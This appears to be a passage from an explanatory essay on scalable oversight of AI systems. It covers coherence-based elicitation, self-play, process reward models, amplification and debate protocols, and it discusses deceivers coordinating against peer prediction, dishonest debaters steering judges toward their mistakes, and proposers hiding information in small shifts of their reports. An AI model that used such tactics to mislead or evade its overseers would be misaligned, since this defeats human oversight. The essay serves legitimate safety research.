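1 − √((4b + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

Suppose the right answers to 1,000 questions take 100 bits, and δ is 0.05. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy would take about 41,000 labelled examples, far more than there are questions. The formula still helps explain the sun-poem result. If the model predicts the evaluator's preferences poorly, b is large and coherence helps little.

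The proof also assumes that the learner balances coherence against its accuracy on labelled examples, which ICM does not have. The paper only conjectures that optimising coherence alone can achieve the same thing, on the grounds that the pretrained model already reflects the data it learned from. The paper also acknowledges that no one has compared coherence directly with other forms of regularisation.

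Its experiments give the idea some support. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems, along with deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately, but the honest solutions scored higher when it measured how well solutions to about five related problems predicted one another.

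Pushing coherence too far can undo some of the gains. In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy averaged 25% at the start and 36% after 40 rounds, but runs peaked at 46% on average, about halfway through. As with the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw, finding the peak requires knowing the true answers.

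### When wrong answers predict each other

A mistake that affects every answer can raise these scores by making the answers more predictable. If the system always underestimates maintenance costs for tunnels, its approval of one tunnel helps to predict its approval of the next. An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that ICM's errors follow patterns like this. When they replaced its labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were placed at random, the model learned less. ICM's mistakes seem to match the model's own understanding of the task.

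*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* responds to this worry by arguing that a false set of answers should conflict with much of the model's other knowledge, which would make it less coherent. The paper leaves open whether this is enough to identify the true answers. It also argues that an answer optimised to be plausible alongside many related ones would in effect have to be truthful. That seems too strong, because answers that share an error about tunnels could still be plausible alongside one another.

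Coordination is a more direct threat to peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested groups of four Llama models containing one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still scored better when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. The deceivers were instructed separately and could not agree on a story. Copies of a model trained on the score might find a common cue without communicating, since a map that looks tidy to one copy would look tidy to the others.

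Pretrained models also learn the mistakes in human writing. A model trained only on nineteenth-century physics could probably predict physicists' belief in the aether easily from everything else they wrote. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, partly because some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to everyday moral questions with four open models. Its labels were at least 81% accurate on one large collection, about as good as the output of models trained on human labels. But accuracy here meant agreement with the people who had labelled the collection. The result shows that ICM can recover common moral opinions, but a model that had absorbed people's moral mistakes would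 score just as well.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no true labels to check against. The transit evaluator can at least test for the cues it suspects. It could take some old plans that had tidy maps but turned out badly, and some that had messy maps but turned out well, and see which group the method scores higher.

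## Using self-play to compare an output with its rivals

An evaluator who can't tell whether plan A is good can have a second copy of the system look for a plan the evaluator would prefer. If the copy searches hard and fails, that is some evidence for A. Self-play can also make it easier to compare A with a rival plan B. The system can play out both plans, taking every role itself, until it reaches results the evaluator can understand.

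### Two copies propose rival plans

Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons* starts from the difficulty of rating one action by itself. The right score depends on the system's capabilities and the other actions available to it, and the evaluator often has no clear sense of either. Noise makes rating even harder. If the evaluator scores plans out of 100 with an independent typical error of 10 points on each, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 14 points, enough to hide a real difference of five. An evaluator who compares the plans side by side can ignore whatever they have in common.

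Christiano therefore asks the evaluator only for comparisons. Let M(a, a′) be a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if action a is better than action a′, with M(a′, a) = −M(a, a′). Two copies of the system propose a and a′. The first receives M(a, a′) as its reward and the second receives M(a′, a). These rewards always add to zero, so the copies are playing a zero-sum game.

One model can play both sides, so the scheme needs little change to ordinary training. The developer draws two proposals from the current model, has the evaluator compare them, and trains the model to make the winner more likely. If the evaluator's comparisons come from a consistent score V, so that M(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), playing to win is the same as maximising V. But people's comparisons can also be cyclic, favouring a over b, b over c, and c over a.

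### When preferences are circular

Suppose the evaluator prefers A to B because A serves the eastern suburbs. It prefers B to plan C because B is cheaper, and C to A because C would open sooner. Each win is worth 1. If both copies propose A, either can gain by switching to C. The other can then gain by switching to B, and the first can gain by switching back to A.

The game is stable only if each copy proposes each of the three plans a third of the time. Every plan then wins as often as it loses, and neither copy can gain by changing its mix. This is the game's minimax equilibrium, in which each copy's mix does as well as possible against the strongest reply.

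Now add a plan D, which beats A but loses to B and C:

| Plan | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average against the equal mix of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mix stays the same, and neither copy proposes D. An evaluator who saw only A and D would have picked D.

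The strength of the preferences can change the mix. If A beats B by 0.6, but B beats C and C beats A by only 0.2 each, the copies propose A and B 20% of the time each and C 60% of the time. They propose C most often because only B beats it, and A's large win over B makes B risky to propose.

Training may never settle on this mix. Christiano claims only that if training converges, it converges to the equilibrium, and the copies might instead keep cycling from A to C to B. A reward predictor that gives each option a single number, like the one trained on video clips, can't represent this circular preference. If it were trained on each pair equally often, it would give all three plans the same number.

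### What it means for a plan to survive

At equilibrium, every plan that the copies still propose averages 0 against the mix, and no other plan averages more than 0. So no plan can do better than A against every proposal in the mix, because its average would then be above 0. D, for example, beats A directly but does worse than A against B.

A real system can't consider every possible plan, so if A survives comparison with its rivals, the evaluator learns that the system couldn't find an alternative the evaluator would reliably prefer to A.

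That guarantee is much weaker than saying A is good. If every plan the system can produce has a bridge too low for the trains, A can survive with one too. If the evaluator never notices low bridges, neither copy gains anything by raising them. If the evaluator likes tidy maps, the surviving plans will tend to have tidy maps. Christiano considers the guarantee basically enough to be happy with an AI's behaviour, but this seems to assume that the evaluator prefers better plans.

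The rival copy in this game can only make a counterproposal. In debate, which is self-play with arguments, it could also point out the bridge.

### Playing a position out

In a game, a computer can try both options, but a city can build only one of the plans, so the evaluator has to compare them before seeing how either turns out.

Suppose a chess beginner is playing White and can't decide between two moves. From the position after each move, the beginner has a strong engine play both sides to the end of the game 100 times, with enough randomness that the games differ. These continuations are called playouts, or rollouts. White wins 62 games after the first move and 50 after the second, a result the beginner can read without understanding any of the moves.

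The gap could still be luck. The standard error of the difference between the two win rates is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.070

The gap of 0.12 is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. If the moves were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 9% of the time. With 400 games from each move and the same win rates, the standard error halves to 0.035 and the gap is 3.4 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

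Small differences take many games to detect. If the real gap were two percentage points, the beginner would need to play about 5,000 games from each move for that gap to equal two standard errors.

The win rates also depend on who plays the rest of the game. The first move may be better only if White follows it with a long, precise attack that the engine can find and the beginner can't. A transit plan that works only under excellent management has the same problem.

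### Scoring a step of reasoning

Language models can play out a piece of reasoning in the same way. If a solution of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) ends in a wrong answer, the answer alone doesn't show which step caused the failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a credit-assignment problem.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took an idea from game-playing programs and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they had a second model, the completer, finish the solution eight times from that step, then compared the results with the known answer. The step's score is either the share of completions that succeed (a soft score) or 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise (a hard score).

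They used the hard scores to train a process reward model, which rates each step of a new solution without needing playouts. When this model chose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 93.3%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote. On harder competition problems, the figures were 47.0% and 45.4%.

To check the scores themselves, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard scores from four completions by a larger completer matched 86% of these labels, but using more completions lowered the match. This can happen because each extra completion is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. If a completer does so 10% of the time, at least one of four completions will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. A soft score would stay near 10%.

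The 86% figure may also be inflated. The 160 steps came from problems in a standard training set, and the completer had trained on an expanded version of that set. When the researchers removed those problems from the completer's training data, its scores matched the human labels much less closely.

### A promising step can still be wrong

Later tests were less favourable. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from playouts, a language-model judge, and people. They tested how well each model found the first error in a solution and how well it chose among eight solutions. The error-finding score in the table is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, averaged over four benchmarks.

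| Source of the labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Accuracy when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| No labels (majority vote) | none | not applicable | 66.2% |

Human labels worked best overall for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data. Playout labels were better at this on grade-school problems but fell far behind on olympiad-level ones. Playout labels had a slight lead at choosing solutions, though none of the three label types beat a majority vote.

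Zhang and colleagues explain that playouts measure how likely a solution is to succeed from its current point, not whether the latest step is correct. A completer can repair an earlier mistake or make a new one after a correct step. An evaluator choosing between two positions may need to know only the chance of future success, but one checking a proof's validity needs to know whether each step is correct.

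A stronger completer doesn't necessarily fix this. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard scores from seven Qwen models with human labels and found agreement of 61% to 67%. The largest model, at 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model reached nearly 66%. Stronger models may solve more problems but also repair more mistakes, which makes wrong steps look good.

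Xie and colleagues then had another model look for completions that succeeded only by explicitly correcting the step in question, and counted these as failures. In the best case, this raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 71%. This method can't help when a correct step scores badly because the completer fails later. Zhang and colleagues instead kept only solutions where the playouts and a model judge placed the first error at the same point. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well for finding errors as training on all the judge's labels.

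Playouts remained in use in 2026. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) labels a partial solution "survivable" if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, the same rule as the hard score. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes VinePPO, a training method that compares a solution's result with the average result of K other continuations from the same point. If three of ten continuations succeed, the solution earns 0.7 for succeeding or −0.3 for failing. The amount of computation grows with both K and the length of the solution.

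Developers can avoid some of that computation by replaying only from steps that look suspicious. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), researchers at Meta had a model guess where its failed attempt went wrong, return to that step and try several new continuations. Training on the results worked better than training on restarts from random steps, and better than a standard method that gives every token in a solution the same credit.

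### What a playout needs

Each playout must end in a result that the evaluator can check without the system's help. Chess has checkmate, and the maths experiments had known answers. The transit evaluator has no answer key, but could check whether trains in a simulated network keep to the timetable. Checking whether the city had become a better place to live would be much harder. Even a clear result, such as a correct answer, can mislead if the system reached it through wrong steps.

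The simulation must also be accurate. A chess program applies the real rules, whereas a transit simulation relies on assumptions about how people will behave. More playouts reduce random error but not the bias from these assumptions. Suppose B would really meet its ridership target two percentage points more often than A, but the simulation overstates A's success rate by eight points. A then appears to be six points ahead. After 100 simulated decades for each plan, this gap is within one standard error. After 10,000, it is more than eight standard errors, and the evaluator is almost certain that the wrong plan is better.

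If the same system plays every role, self-play can also hide its blind spots. KataGo, which misjudges large rings of stones, would probably rate a ring as safe after playing both sides, because neither side would find the attack. In the transit simulation, the system might play the operator, the contractors and the residents. If it doesn't predict that residents will try to block a demolition, the simulation won't include that possibility. The evaluator could give some of these roles to a different system, or to a person whose job is to make the plan fail.

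### Teaching AlphaZero's choices to grandmasters

Playouts can show that one move is better than another without explaining why. But an evaluator who studies enough playouts might learn to recognise good moves directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this on some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

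The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search favoured with continuations it had rejected. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the favoured line. Formally, they found the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that, at every step t,

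v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity on the favoured line and a rejected one, respectively. The inequality is reversed for patterns that AlphaZero seemed to avoid. Each vector is a candidate concept, and positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of it.

The next two filters removed most of the candidates. The researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, then checked whether training it on examples improved its play in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct as well from the network's activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

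Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in example positions. Next they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and each player worked on three or four of them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
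|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows why the continuation matters. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, that weakness let White make a queen sacrifice that would have lost the game without the pawn move.

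All four players improved, but the sample is very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, the standard error must be at least 0.3, given how many scores rose and fell. The average gain could still be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, but this assumes that results for concepts taught to the same player are independent.

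The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured how well the players learned to predict AlphaZero. In chess, that is close to learning to play better, because AlphaZero is stronger than any person and plays to win. A transit evaluator who studied the choices of a system biased toward tidier maps might improve just as much, but only at predicting that system's choices.

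## Splitting a question into parts and debating the disputed part

An evaluator who can't judge plan A as a whole may still be able to judge whether its trams can climb a particular hill. In amplification, the evaluator divides the hard question into easier ones like this, has AI assistants answer them, and combines the answers.

### A tree of questions

In their paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two transit designs. The person first asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance, disruption during the works, and how to weigh present costs against later ones. The construction question splits further into finding comparable projects, estimating what they cost, and working out how this one differs.

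Each assistant can answer its question from a few pages of a long document, so nobody has to understand the whole plan at once. Combining the answers still requires value judgments, such as how to weigh a quicker journey against a demolished street.

Iterated amplification repeats this as the system improves:

1. A person splits a question, copies of the current system answer the parts, and the person combines their answers.
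2. The developer trains the system to give the combined answer directly.
3. The improved system takes over as the assistant, and the person uses it on harder questions.

At first the system's answers are useless, so the person can answer only simple questions, and the system learns to copy those answers. With its help, the person can then answer questions one level harder, and so on. If each question splits into ten, a system that has learned three levels can answer a question that splits into 1,000 at the bottom level, without anyone working through them all. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

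Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But the demonstrations came from a program written to split these problems correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real ones.

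Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, uses the assistants to judge outputs rather than to produce answers for another system to imitate. One system might learn to forecast ridership and another to estimate maintenance costs. Both then help a person score whole transit plans, and those scores train a planning system. That system could later help people judge something harder, such as a regional housing policy. In both methods, one generation of assistants can pass its mistakes on to the next through training.

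### How errors add up

Suppose the verdict on plan A depends on 20 answers, each 99% reliable, and one wrong answer makes the verdict wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If each of the 20 answers depends on 20 smaller ones, there are 400 smaller answers, and the chance that all of them are right is about 2%. Even with only 20 answers, each would need to be 99.95% reliable for the evaluator to be 99% sure that all of them are right.

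Errors matter much less when the answers are added or averaged. If a total cost is the sum of 20 items of similar size, and each estimate has an independent typical error of 10%, the total has a typical error of about 2%. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how the parts combine and whether the assistants' errors are independent.

In the toy experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, but some errors were easy to catch. To find a path, for example, the system had to name the first point along the way. The splitting program checked whether that point was next to the start and returned a question mark if it wasn't. The evaluator could build similar checks into the transit tree.

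### Questions that resist splitting

Some problems have parts that depend on one another. For example, the best site for a tram depot depends on the routes, and the best routes depend on where the depot is. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it whole. They argue that splitting the problem only has to improve the answer a little, since a slightly better answer is still worth learning from.

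*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes other difficult cases. An argument may depend on concepts that the evaluator doesn't understand and that nobody has made precise enough to apply mechanically. Or the right conclusion may come from weighing many kinds of evidence in a way people can't yet explain. An experienced planner's sense that a district will resist a new line might be an example.

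A more practical difficulty is that the evaluator has to think of the right questions. Someone who has never considered the height of bridges won't ask about it, however good the assistants are. In a debate, finding that question is an opponent's job.

### Following only the disputed branch

The basic version of debate is a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things.

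Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge favors Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each system has to answer only the latest objection, rather than list everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. The debate should end when one side has no reply, which may be some time after the judge first feels sure.

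A debate can be far shorter than the full case for an answer, because two systems that disagree about the result of a long calculation must also disagree about some part of it, and the judge can ignore the rest. Suppose one system, the proposer, says that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are really 25. The proposer has to give separate counts for 1–50 and 51–100 that add up to 26. The other system, the challenger, says which count is wrong, and the proposer has to split that range in turn.

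| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, the proposer has to claim that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. The same approach works for a calculation of a million steps. The proposer states the intermediate result at the halfway point, the challenger says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single step, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

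Alternatively, the proposer can write out every step at the start, and the challenger can point directly to a wrong one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that the judge then has to read only log₂ s + 3 bits of the record for a computation built from s simple logical operations. For a million operations, this is about 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation the challenger picked, one for its claimed output, and two for its inputs.

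### What the judge can learn from an attack

The challenger wins by exposing a single error, so a capable challenger will attack the claim it rates as weakest. If that claim holds up, the judge has some reason to trust the claims the challenger didn't attack. If the challenger can only object to something minor, such as the colours on the map, it probably hasn't found a more serious error.

A debater's failure to challenge a claim can also be evidence that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel, which can't be faked. If one player says a certain pixel is green and the other doesn't reveal it to disprove the claim, the second player has in effect admitted that it is green.

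The challenger's silence deserves more weight the more likely the challenger was to expose a flaw if there was one. Suppose it defeats a good plan 5% of the time with an objection that wrongly convinces the judge. The likelihood ratio in favour of a plan that survives is then 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, if the challenger exposes bad plans 90% of the time, but only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, if it exposes them 10% of the time. A challenger that is a copy of the proposer may well be closer to the second case, since it could overlook the same low bridge the proposer missed.

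The judge learns more if both sides have to commit to their answers in advance. In an early test by Irving and colleagues, an honest player and a liar revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer.

### What perfect debaters could establish

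Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to ask which questions debate could help a judge answer. A judge working alone can answer only the questions it can solve efficiently. If one system can show it a solution, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a workable timetable exists. It can answer still more if a second system can attack the solution, and more again if the first system can reply.

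If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which interactive proofs also cover. One example is determining who wins a game of Go of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve anything like it.

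It also doesn't explain why a second system is necessary, because an interactive proof needs only one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that those single-system results require a precise mathematical definition of the task. The results fail in general if the computation has to consult a black box, which gives answers but can't be examined. Human judgment is a black box in this sense. Competition between two systems makes efficient checking possible again, though some problems may not need competition. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single system justifies computations that consult a black box.

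### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computation, so if telling the truth takes much more computation than lying, the liar may win. Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in the 2023 paper, deals with this by requiring the proposer to write out its whole argument in enough detail that a person with unlimited patience could check every step. The challenger then points to one step it considers wrong.

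The honest side needs only a reasonable amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would have to look at only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

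A fixed number of human answers can still be large. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version of the protocol that allows for random variation. To settle a challenge, the judge collects 192d² log 100 human answers to the disputed question, where d is 150 times K, a measure of how strongly the final result depends on individual judgments. If K is 1, that is about 20 million answers. These constants come from a proof and are probably far from the smallest that would work, but nobody could run the protocol as written with human judges.

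Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. For plan A, it might mean documenting every assumption behind every forecast, including thousands that nobody disputes. The halving method avoids this because the proposer expands only the disputed branch. However, it has a weakness that a dishonest proposer can exploit.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, the challenger always knew which half was wrong. The obfuscated arguments problem arises when the challenger can tell that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says it had arisen unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

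Their example is a proposer that falsely claims a number is prime, such as 8,051, which is 83 × 97. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90 for 8,051. The proposer therefore makes nine claims: that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 19, and so on up to 89. Only the claim about 80–89 is false.

A challenger can find a factor of 8,051 by trying every possibility, but no known method can factor the product of two random 300-digit primes in a reasonable time. A standard test, Miller–Rabin, can still quickly show that such a number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Both sides then know that one of the proposer's claims is false, but neither knows which. If the proposer splits the disputed range into ten parts each time, the challenger would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row. After one wrong guess, it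 is disputing a true claim, and the proposer can win by telling the truth from then on.

Something similar could happen with plan A. The challenger might be confident that the ridership forecast is too high, because no comparable city has come close to it. But if the forecast depends on 10,000 plausible assumptions about individual streets, the challenger may not be able to say which ones are wrong. The judge would be wrong to treat the challenger's failure to identify them as evidence for the forecast.

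### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, the proposer, called the prover, has to find the error. The prover splits its claim into parts as before, and the challenger, called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a question a person can answer.

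In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator can treat each of the ten ranges as equally likely to be the one that contains a factor, so it gives each claim that a range has no factor a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't find the factor either. Its claim about whichever range it picks is probably true, but then the estimate was only ten percentage points too low. After another split into ten, the error is about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little, and the estimator wins if neither side can locate a flaw.

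The protocol also has to protect an honest prover from an estimator that could reject a sound argument by giving every part a slightly low probability. It compares the estimates from one round to the next and rewards a prover that correctly predicts how they are inconsistent. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover that exposes a false estimate near the end recovers what it lost earlier.

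This protection works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. If two thirds of a large collection of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. If a conclusion holds only if all q of its parts are true, ρ is q.

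Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer its parts correctly, it can always secure a minimum expected reward. They also prove that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover below that level, even if its argument is unstable. Sound but unstable arguments also lose, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

There are several weaknesses in these guarantees:

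- They hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.
- They rely on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then works out the best response to it. An estimator prepared for one dishonest prover may not be prepared for another.
- The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ. With two parts per split this is 64, but with ten it is about a billion.

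An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Worst-case guarantees and their price

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that removes the first two weaknesses. The proposer splits its claim into parts and says which are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

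Suppose the proposer says that a statistical method is justified because two thirds of the relevant papers support it. If most papers don't support it, the proposer must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting the method, so a challenger who doesn't know which claims are false can still expose one at least a quarter of the time by checking a random paper from the list. But if the proposer says that 50 of 99 papers support the method, one false claim is enough to change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it.

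In general, a single debate over an argument with d levels has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false conclusion. The table applies this bound to three-level arguments in which every claim depends on 99 smaller ones, which makes 970,299 questions at the bottom level.

| How each claim depends on its parts | ρ | Chance of exposing a lie in one debate, at least | Debates needed to expose it 99% of the time |
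|---|---|---|---|
| About two thirds are true and a majority is enough | about 4 | 1 in 64 | about 290 |
| 50 are true and 50 are needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 are needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

Debate is a huge saving in the first case. In the third, random debates would take more work than checking the whole tree.

The guarantee now applies to every question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best policy whatever the other side does. This should also make training easier, because neither side has to keep adjusting to the other's tactics. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgments can't be much lower. If people's judgment is a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different, any protocol that reliably reaches the right verdict needs a number of judgments roughly proportional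 to ρᵈ.

This result limits what the halving method can do. A calculation is correct only if both of its halves are, so ρ is 2 at each level, and 20 levels give 2²⁰, or about a million. The judge needs only 20 halvings if the challenger can find the mistake, but otherwise random debates take at least as much work as checking all million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

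Plan A involves both kinds of claim. The argument for its ridership forecast could be stable if it draws on dozens of similar lines, most of which attracted enough passengers. The claim that trains can pass under every bridge is not stable, because one low bridge would make it false. The evaluator should probably have someone measure all the bridges.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these theorems assume that the person's answer to the final question is correct, or at least correct on average. If people consistently get such questions wrong, the debaters learn to argue for the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

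Debate may make a judge's rare mistakes more common, because the debaters influence which single question the debate ends with. If a judge is wrong about 1% of questions chosen at random, a dishonest debater will steer towards that 1%. The Go program KataGo had a similar problem with rings of stones, which almost never mattered until an opponent started making them on purpose.

Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion. They suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote, though a vote won't remove a bias that most people share. They also imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which a person can in principle do without knowing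 what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

### True statements chosen to mislead

A debater can also use an honest debate for its own purposes. It can usually win in many ways using only true statements, and the rules let it choose among them. A system defending plan A could answer every objection correctly while choosing examples that all make one contractor look good. The judge would reach the right verdict about plan A but might then hire that contractor for the wrong reasons.

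Holland and colleagues analyse this in doubly-efficient debate with random human judgments. At each step, the proposer reports a probability, and the rules tolerate small errors in it, so the proposer can shift its reports slightly up or down to convey something unrelated to the question. The information each shift reveals grows with the square of its size. But the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a thousand tiny shifts may reveal a lot without affecting who wins.

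As a partial remedy, they have the challenger also look for errors that persist over several rounds. This catches a proposer that keeps pushing in the same direction, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't guarantee that the debate conveys nothing else. The model is also quite narrow, since it measures how much information the judge receives about a hidden fact, not whether the judge notices or acts on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a related open problem, in which debaters hide information in the way they split a claim.

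### Oversight in several steps

Amplification and recursive reward modelling both rely on systems that people already trust to help them oversee stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often a chain like this would hold. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or detect an opponent, and measured how skill on each side changed with a model's general ability. They expressed both as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

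1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Alternatively, the overseer can check a slightly stronger system, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply.

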